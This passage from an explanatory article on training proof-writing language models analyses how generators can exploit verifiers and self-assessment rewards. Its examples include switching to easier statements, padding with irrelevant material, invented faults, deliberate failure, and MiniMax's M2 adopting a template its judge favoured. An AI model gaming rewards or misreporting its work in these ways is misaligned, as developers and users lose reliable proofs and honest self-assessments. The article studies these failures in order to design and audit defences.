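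Under DeepSeek's formula, a generator can get more reward by switching to an easier statement. If it can prove the original theorem 20% of the time and grades itself accurately, its average reward is 0.39. If it proves an easier statement instead and claims success, its average reward equals the verifier's chance of missing the change, so switching gets more reward when that chance is above 39%. If it switches and admits it, it gets 0.24 when the verifier catches the change and 0.76 when it doesn't. That is better than attempting the original theorem if the verifier misses more than 29% of such changes, and better than claiming success if it misses fewer than half.

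The obvious remedy is to check the statement before the proof. *QED* has a verifier compare the original problem word by word with the claim the proof establishes. Any discrepancy fails the proof automatically, and the step-by-step check begins only if the proof passes this and several other structural checks. The experts were satisfied with all 17 proofs the system accepted, but the researchers didn't test the system without the word-by-word comparison, so nobody knows how many altered problems it caught.

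A strict comparison would also penalize a generator for correctly pointing out that a problem is wrong. One problem in the set used by Gonzalez and colleagues required a proof that two statements were equivalent, although one direction was false. When a model gave a valid counterexample, DeepSeek-V3, acting as grader, deducted a quarter of the credit because the answer didn't prove the equivalence. One suggestion is to let the generator declare that it is refuting the problem and have the verifier grade the refutation.

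Even with a formal proof, the statement still needs checking, because Lean can confirm that the proof establishes the formal statement but not that this statement means the same as the original problem. Gonzalez and colleagues considered using Lean but relied on human experts, partly because a model might formalize a weaker claim and prove that.

### Graders that reward the look of a proof

A generator that has learned which kind of writing the verifier tends to accept may not need to change the problem. Gonzalez and colleagues measured how far model graders depart from human judgment by having seven language models grade more than 1,300 proofs from ten fields of mathematics and theoretical computer science. Forty-eight experts with graduate training spent over 1,000 hours grading the same proofs. Where possible, two experts graded each problem's solutions and a third settled disagreements.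 A score of at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 counted as a pass.

| Grader | Share of all proofs passed | Share passed of the proofs that experts failed |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 67.7% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% |

DeepSeek-V3 also failed 12.3% of the proofs that the experts had passed. Its overall pass rate looks close to the experts' partly because these mistakes offset the proofs it wrongly passed. Newer graders may do better, as GPT-5.5 did in the test by Kong and colleagues, though that test used different proofs.

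Some of the leniency seems to come from formatting. Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick gave higher scores to proofs with a higher density of LaTeX, the code that mathematicians use to typeset formulas. The correlations were weak, at 0.17 and 0.16, and better proofs might contain more formulas. But GPT-5.2 Pro, whose scores were closest to the experts' overall, showed no such correlation on the same proofs, so quality probably doesn't explain the whole effect. The graders showed almost no preference for proofs by models from their own family, with the largest effect being 0.03 points.

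Even GPT-5.2 Pro gave credit for work unrelated to the problem. One answer to a question about Venn diagrams was a valid proof about infinitely connected graphs, and one answer to a question about minimum spanning trees proved that a different problem was computationally hard. The experts gave both answers 0, but GPT-5.2 Pro gave both 0.25, with the explanation that the mathematics was coherent. It also gave 0.25 or 0.5 to answers that contained only the problem statement and an error message.

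Such partial credit would matter more in training than in an exam. If every serious attempt at a hard theorem scores 0 and an off-topic proof scores 0.25, GRPO reinforces the off-topic proof. DeepSeek's scale has no 0.25, which gives some protection, but one undeserved 0.5 would have the same effect.

Leniency also depended on the field. Llama 4 Maverick's scores averaged 0.36 above the experts' in combinatorics, while Grok 4's averaged 0.15 below the experts' in complex analysis. Gonzalez and colleagues attribute the harshness to models marking down valid proofs for skipping routine steps, which human experts often allowed. A generator can't choose the field of an assigned problem, but it can choose how much to write out and sometimes which method to use.

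Stricter instructions didn't help much. When Gonzalez and colleagues told the graders to penalize advanced theorems used without derivation, Llama 4 Maverick still passed 72.1% of the proofs that experts had failed, and GPT-5.2 Pro still passed 34.4%. The new instructions did not mention formatting, so a direct warning about it remains untested.

Some evidence suggests that models exploit a grader's habits when they are trained on mathematics. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained models on problems with known answers, using a learned scorer that rates each step of a solution. When they trained on a single reward that combined the step scores, the reward rose but the solutions' correctness stayed flat.

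Agrawal and colleagues' own method uses the step scores only when every solution in a group has a wrong final answer. It credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps, then compares this total with the group's average. They prove that this comparison cancels out a style's effect if the style adds the same amount to every total in the group. But when only some solutions use the style, those solutions still score above average, so training can spread it. A style that adds a little to every step's own score also favors steps at the start of long solutions, because their totals include the most steps.

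### Training against a verifier that cannot see padding

The clearest training experiment on padding comes from outside mathematics. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a computer's access policy had allowed or blocked a request. For example, a policy might stop an intern from emailing customers' personal data to an outside address.

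Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the destination, which allow only 124,416 combinations. A program can check all of them to find exactly which features settled the decision, so the researchers could calculate the true quality of every explanation. An explanation scores well if it cites the features that mattered and leaves out the rest.

The verifier that supplied the reward checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so citing every feature always passed. In one explanation from late in training, the model cited eight features, of which only three mattered. The verifier gave this explanation a score of 1.00, but its true quality was 0.55.

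After 150 training steps, the model's average reward on 96 new cases was 0.940, while the true quality of its explanations had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. In a second run, true quality ended at 0.639. When Arunkumar and colleagues used true quality as the reward instead, it reached 0.838 and 0.905 in two runs. The padded explanations cited more features in fewer words, so a limit on length wouldn't have stopped the padding.

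A proof generator could pad a proof with true but irrelevant lemmas. It could also pad its self-analysis with real but trivial faults, which DeepSeek's meta-verifier would probably not penalize. *QED* reports a related problem in prompted agents, which explained routine steps at length but skipped over the hard ones with phrases such as "clearly".

To counter padding, Arunkumar and colleagues recommend penalizing surplus material in the reward. Their runs support this. The model cited fewer features when the reward penalized irrelevant ones. It padded its explanations again under a second verifier, which rewarded the share of necessary features cited without penalizing unnecessary ones.

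It is harder to say what is surplus in a proof, since an extra lemma may make the argument easier to follow. One suggestion is to delete the lemma and check whether the proof still holds. QED instead makes the prover mark its hard, original steps. The verifier then checks the marked passages for vague wording and for routine steps mislabelled as hard. When the researchers removed this requirement in tests on two problems, the prover worked out the easier half of the result and only sketched the harder half.

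### Auditing a verifier before training

Arunkumar and colleagues also show how to look for such weaknesses before training. For each of 60 requests, they wrote explanations of known quality. Some were accurate. Others cited half of the necessary features, every feature, only irrelevant features or no features, or gave the wrong decision. They measured the *selection error*, which is how often the verifier preferred the worse of two explanations, with a tie counting as half. They also calculated how far the verifier's scores were above or below the true quality on average.

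| What the verifier does | Selection error | Average score minus true quality | True quality after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures true quality exactly | 0 | 0 | 0.84 and 0.91 |
| Uses a language model to identify the cited features | 0.09 | −0.07 | 0.87 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.68 and 0.65 |
| Checks only that the cited features suffice | 0.21 | +0.19 | 0.67 and 0.64 |
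| Checks only the decision | 0.45 | +0.16 | 0.71 |

The random misreadings did almost as much damage as the verifier's failure to notice padding, but they were easier to detect. They made the measured reward lower than the true quality, so a developer would have seen that something was wrong. When the verifier overlooked padding, the measured reward was nearly perfect.

The verifier that checked only the decision had the highest selection error, but it did less damage. It gave every explanation in a group the same reward in 137 of 150 steps, so the model learned very little from it.

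The audit predicts the kind of failure better than its severity. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the padding experiment ten times with different software and several model setups. Quality was lower than with the exact reward in all ten runs, but only by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original runs. None of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference. They carried out the version of the audit shown in the table after the original runs, so it was a prediction only for the repetitions.

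Nobody can calculate the true quality of a written proof, so an audit of a proof verifier would have to start with proofs that experts have graded. A developer could rewrite each one with denser formulas, plainer language or more routine detail without changing the mathematics, and the verifier's score should stay the same. Other versions could contain a real defect, such as an added assumption or a proof of only a special case, and the score should fall. This adaptation is a suggestion, but it would directly test for the weaknesses that Gonzalez and colleagues found.

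### When the model proposes its own problems

Shao and colleagues took their contest problems from a fixed list. The generator could make a problem easier only by misstating it, and checking its version against the list would reveal the change. In self-play, one model (the setter) proposes problems and another (the solver) attempts them, so there is no original statement to check against.

Self-play systems commonly reward the setter when the solver fails, to encourage hard problems. But the solver also fails when a problem makes no sense or has a wrong reference answer. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (Lai, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the setter supply a solution with each problem and adds a verifier to check the pair. If the verifier rejects the pair, the setter earns nothing. Otherwise it earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, so a valid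 problem that the solver gets right 30% of the time earns 0.7.

They first tried this on integrals, where a program can check a solution by differentiating it. The share of valid problems rose from 30.6% to 75.5% over 200 training steps. The valid problems got harder only after the first 50 steps. The solver's success rate on them rose from 36% to 42% during those steps, then fell to 18% by the end.

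The resulting problems were also better for training. After three rounds, the solver solved 51.0% of a set of competition integrals, up from 28.8%. It reached only 30.5% with R-Zero, an earlier method that treats the solver's most common answer as correct.

Lai and colleagues did not reward self-scores. If they had, without a validity check, a model that both proposed and proved theorems could have been rewarded twice for an impossible problem. It could propose a false theorem, fail to prove it and correctly report the failure. Under DeepSeek's weights, it would earn up to 0.24 for the report in addition to the full reward for a hard problem. If nothing rewarded difficulty, the model would do best to propose trivial theorems, since a correct proof that it recognizes as correct earns 1.00.

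Checking validity is harder for proofs than for integrals because a language model has to do the checking. Gonzalez and colleagues used a problem set that included one false algebra statement, and some models "proved" it with made-up properties. Nearly all the model graders gave those proofs a score of 0.9. A setter could get a false theorem past such graders by attaching a similar proof.

### Subtracting what was already predictable

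A more general remedy would reward a self-score only for matching the verifier's score better than an outside prediction does. A separate model would predict the verifier's score from the finished proof. The generator would then earn 0.24 times the difference between its own agreement with the verifier and the separate model's agreement.

In the example with two styles, suppose the outside model predicts the verdicts correctly as often as the generator does. The self-assessment reward then averages zero for both styles, leaving 0.456 for the short arguments and 0.395 for the long calculations, so the more reliable style now earns more. The generator still earns more by grading accurately, because its self-score doesn't affect the outside model's guess.

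This remedy is also only a suggestion, and the generator could exploit it by planting a flaw that the verifier will find but the outside model will miss. By reporting the flaw, it could earn a reward of up to 0.24. A serious attempt whose self-score is no better than the outside model's guess earns only 0.76 times its chance of success. On theorems that it proves less than 32% of the time, the generator could therefore earn more by planting a flaw than by attempting a real proof. Retraining the outside model on such proofs would reduce the gain, but the generator could look for new flaws that the retrained model misses.

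Applying the self-assessment reward only to tokens outside the proof, as in OpenAI's confession training, avoids this difficulty. The proof then earns nothing extra for being easy to grade, so there is no need to subtract the predictable part.

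## NVIDIA's 2026 olympiad system, which dropped the self-assessment reward

The simplest countermeasure is to stop rewarding self-scores. NVIDIA did this when it trained a system for the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, where it scored 30 of 42 points, one more than the cutoff for a gold medal. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) report that they largely followed DeepSeek's reward design but set the weight of the proof reward to 1 and the weight of the self-assessment reward to 0. They give no reason for the change and didn't train a comparison model with the self-assessment reward. A strong proof generator can therefore do without this reward, but nobody knows whether NVIDIA's would have been better or worse with it.

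### What remained of the self-evaluations

NVIDIA separately trained two specialist models from Nemotron 3 Ultra, a general-purpose model with 550 billion parameters. The SFT model learned by imitating examples (supervised fine-tuning), and the RL model learned by reinforcement learning.

Self-evaluation was a large part of the SFT model's training. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote and revised proofs of about 15,800 olympiad-style problems, and Moshkov and colleagues kept a proof only if a self-evaluation followed it. The final collection had about 126,500 proofs and revisions, 236,000 gradings of proofs and 52,000 checks of gradings. The researchers kept every valid grading with a score of 0.5 or 1 but only a sample of those with a 0, so that wrong proofs wouldn't dominate. Kong and colleagues added their repaired proofs for a similar reason.

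The RL model's training started from the original model, so it didn't include these examples. But the prompts still asked for a self-evaluation after each solution, according to the model's documentation, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Labs Ultra Math RL*. The model therefore kept scoring itself, though the scores no longer affected its reward. When it writes a wrong proof, training now discourages a self-score of 0 as much as a self-score of 1, and on average favors neither score. Any honesty in the self-scores has to come from the original model. Moshkov and colleagues don't report how often NVIDIA's models call flawed proofs correct, which is the problem DeepSeek's reward was meant to fix.

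The competition system hardly needed honest self-scores because it used separate judgments to choose which proofs to revise and submit. NVIDIA prompted the final judges to ignore any self-evaluation. It used the self-score only to break ties in a different ranking method, which it tested but didn't adopt. An honest self-score would be much more useful to a mathematician who runs one model once, without a panel of graders.

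Rewarding only the proof improved the proofs. On 30 practice problems worth 210 points, the original model scored 162 when it wrote, graded and revised its own proofs, the SFT model scored 165, and the RL model scored 180. All three together scored 188. An outside jury of three language models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), not human experts, assigned these scores.

### Training on problems the model sometimes solves

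Without a self-assessment reward, the generator learns nothing from a group of proofs that all score 0. NVIDIA reduced the number of such groups by having the original model try each training problem four times and keeping only the problems it solved one, two or three times. This left 9,597 problems.

During training, the RL model wrote 16 answers to each problem. The table shows how the filter treats problems of different difficulty, assuming all attempts at a given problem have the same chance of success.

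| Success rate on a problem | Chance that it passes the filter | Chance that all 16 answers fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 85% |
| 5% | 19% | 44% |
| 20% | 59% | 3% |
| 50% | 88% | under 0.01% |

The filter removes most of the very hard problems, though a few get through because of one lucky attempt. The large groups also help, because a group of four would be much more likely to contain only failed answers. Moshkov and colleagues also used dynamic sampling, which replaces groups whose answers all earn the same reward.

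Other training at NVIDIA suggests that problems too hard for a model can harm its training. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model to repair software and found that problems on which no answer scored above 0.5 made training less stable and less effective. They excluded those problems from the updates.

The same filter could help a developer who keeps the self-assessment reward, because it would strengthen the generator's incentive to grade its proofs accurately. Under DeepSeek's weights, accurate grading earns 0.24p more reward than always grading the proofs as wrong, where p is the success rate. This advantage is ten times larger on a problem that the generator solves half the time (0.12) than on one that it solves 5% of the time (0.012).

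The drawback is that the generator gets little practice on theorems it can't prove, where readers most need it to admit failure. It would have to learn to do this on easier problems and then apply it to harder ones.

### An audit of the verifiers

In the competition, all three models wrote proofs, starting with 384 attempts per problem. The RL and SFT models then each graded every proof eight times. The system accepted a proof only if all 16 gradings gave it a 1. Otherwise it revised the best proofs and tried again, for up to eight rounds.

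Moshkov and colleagues tested this rule on 300 proofs from the practice problems, counting a proof as correct if the outside jury gave it all seven points. Their percentages imply that 123 proofs were correct and 177 were not.

| Verifier | Gradings of 1 needed to accept | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| RL model | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
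| SFT model | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| RL and SFT models (used in the competition) | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| RL and SFT models | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |

The competition panel accepted 25 proofs, of which 23 were correct. One of the other two had only a minor slip. The other got 0 from the jury because it relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample disproved its answer. All three NVIDIA models had given this proof full marks in all 24 of their gradings, so no voting rule could have caught the error. (The sample contains unusually many difficult, high-scoring proofs, so the percentages are useful for comparing the rules but don't show how often each error happens in general.)

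A strict panel suits a search because wrongly accepting a proof ends the search, while a wrongly rejected proof can still be revised, or submitted if the panel accepts nothing better.

The RL model judged proofs much more strictly than the original model did, although NVIDIA had rewarded it only for writing them. Most of the change seems to come from accepting fewer proofs overall, rather than from getting better at telling correct proofs from wrong ones. The original model was 2.4 times as likely to accept a correct proof as a wrong one, and the RL model was 2.9 times as likely. For the SFT model, which was trained on hundreds of thousands of gradings, the ratio was about 7, though this figure is uncertain because it is based on only eight wrongly accepted proofs.

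This strictness would be a problem if the panel's verdict also determined a self-assessment reward. Suppose DeepSeek's formula used that verdict, counting acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0. For a correct proof, an honest self-score of 1 would match the verdict 18.7% of the time, while a self-score of 0, justified by an invented fault, would match it 81.3% of the time. The dishonest score would earn more if the meta-verifier accepted more than 23% of the invented faults. So even though the panel is good at rejecting bad proofs, using it this way could train the generator to invent faults in correct ones. A developer could avoid this by using the strict verdict for the proof reward and a more balanced grader for the self-score, though nobody appears to have tested this combination.

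### Problems 3 and 6

The olympiad's official graders gave NVIDIA's system 30 points, with full marks on four of the six problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. The system's own gradings, converted to the olympiad's scale, had put its total at about 32. The outside jury, which graded the proofs after the contest, also gave them about 32.

Moshkov and colleagues trace the whole difference to Problems 3 and 6 and suspect a blind spot that language models share. The evidence for this is limited to about two points on two problems. The panel also never fully accepted either proof, and the search continued on both problems until time ran out. The graders seem to have been too generous with partial credit, but they didn't mistake the proofs for complete ones.

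The outside jury made the same mistake, even though its three models come from three other companies and it had caught the invalid symmetry argument that all of NVIDIA's models missed. A developer therefore can't assume that a verifier from another company will make different mistakes from the generator.

A reward for agreeing with a verifier would give the generator an incentive to repeat such a mistake, as in the earlier example of the invalid subtraction. Dropping the self-assessment reward removes this incentive, but the proof still gets undeserved credit.

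The panel's scores were still somewhat useful on these problems. NVIDIA let the search on Problem 6 continue after the contest, and after more than eight hours it found a proof that the panel scored higher than the submitted one. Independent mathematicians, who didn't have the official marking scheme, gave the new proof four points out of seven.

Giving the lowest grades more weight may partly correct for the grader's inflated scores. Yang, Liu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale grade each of DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs on the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench 64 times. Its grades averaged 73.8%, compared with 61.9% from human experts. The score fell to 57.7% when they gave a proof 0 if any of its grades was 0. NVIDIA used the same grader, though not necessarily the same prompt, to decide which training problems its model had solved, so some of those solutions were probably wrong.

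### What other developers did with the reward

Nemotron-Cascade 2 has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion at a time. It learned to write and grade proofs only by imitating about 410,000 proofs and 400,000 gradings by DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning only for other skills, such as following instructions and programming. The model still solved five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad by repeatedly writing, grading and revising its proofs. A human expert graded four of those solutions, and a language model graded the fifth.

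The self-assessment reward may still have influenced Nemotron-Cascade 2 indirectly. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek built components of DeepSeekMath-V2 into V3.2-Speciale, the model that Nemotron-Cascade 2 imitated. If the reward was one of those components, it could have affected the examples Nemotron-Cascade 2 learned from. DeepSeek describes training separate experts for different fields for its later V4 models, partly with GRPO, and then combining them into one model. In that description, DeepSeek doesn't say whether the experts were rewarded for grading their own work.

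*FABSVer* (2026), a method for training models to solve mathematics problems and check their solutions in the same answer, keeps the self-assessment reward but changes the amounts. A correct solution earns 1 if the model judges it correctly and 0.5 if the model misjudges it. A wrong solution earns 0.25 if the model recognizes that it is wrong and 0 otherwise. Recognizing a correct solution therefore adds twice as much reward as recognizing a wrong one, whereas DeepSeek's formula adds the same amount for both.

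This makes always confessing less attractive. It earns 0.25 + 0.25p on average, while always claiming success earns p, so confessing earns more only when p is below one third, instead of one half. But on problems the model solves 15% of the time, confessing still earns 0.29 and claiming success only 0.15.

The change also gives a model that always confesses more incentive to fail on purpose, because a correct solution adds only 0.25 to that model's reward. If 10% of serious attempts ran out of space and earned nothing, the model would get a higher average reward by failing on purpose whenever its chance of success was below about 11%. Under DeepSeek's formula, the threshold was about 5%.

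The Chinese company MiniMax took a different approach and, unlike NVIDIA, explained why. In *MaxProof*, which describes how MiniMax trained its M3 model to write proofs, the researchers say their models weren't yet good enough at checking proofs to provide a reliable reward, so they used other companies' models as verifiers. Three differently configured verifiers scored each proof, and it received the lowest of their scores.

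M3 still learned to find errors, but in separate training. One copy of the model read proofs collected during the earlier training, listed their errors and gave a verdict. Naming the right errors counted for 70% of its reward and the verdict for 30%. MiniMax balanced the four possible verdicts in the training data. This separate training did not reward the copy that wrote the proofs for making them easy to grade. MiniMax later merged the error-finding copy's skills into the final model.

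MiniMax also excluded any group of proofs whose rewards were nearly equal, because small differences are often noise. This filter might not combine well with DeepSeek's self-assessment reward, which can separate the answers by at most 0.24 when every proof in a group fails. A strict filter might therefore discard the groups in which the generator learns to mark its failed proofs as failed.

Dropping the self-assessment reward doesn't stop a generator from exploiting the proof reward. MiniMax saw this happen when it trained M3's predecessor, M2, on proofs graded by a single judge. The share of proofs that got a high score in training but a low one from an independent grader rose from about 2.9% to 8.0%. The proofs nearly tripled in length, from 3,500 to 10,000 characters, and the share that opened with "We are given" rose from 10% to 90%. Between 70% and 80% of the proofs eventually used a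 fixed template, with numbered steps and sections headed "Verification". The model had learned to include these sections because the judge gave higher scores to proofs that appeared to check their own work.
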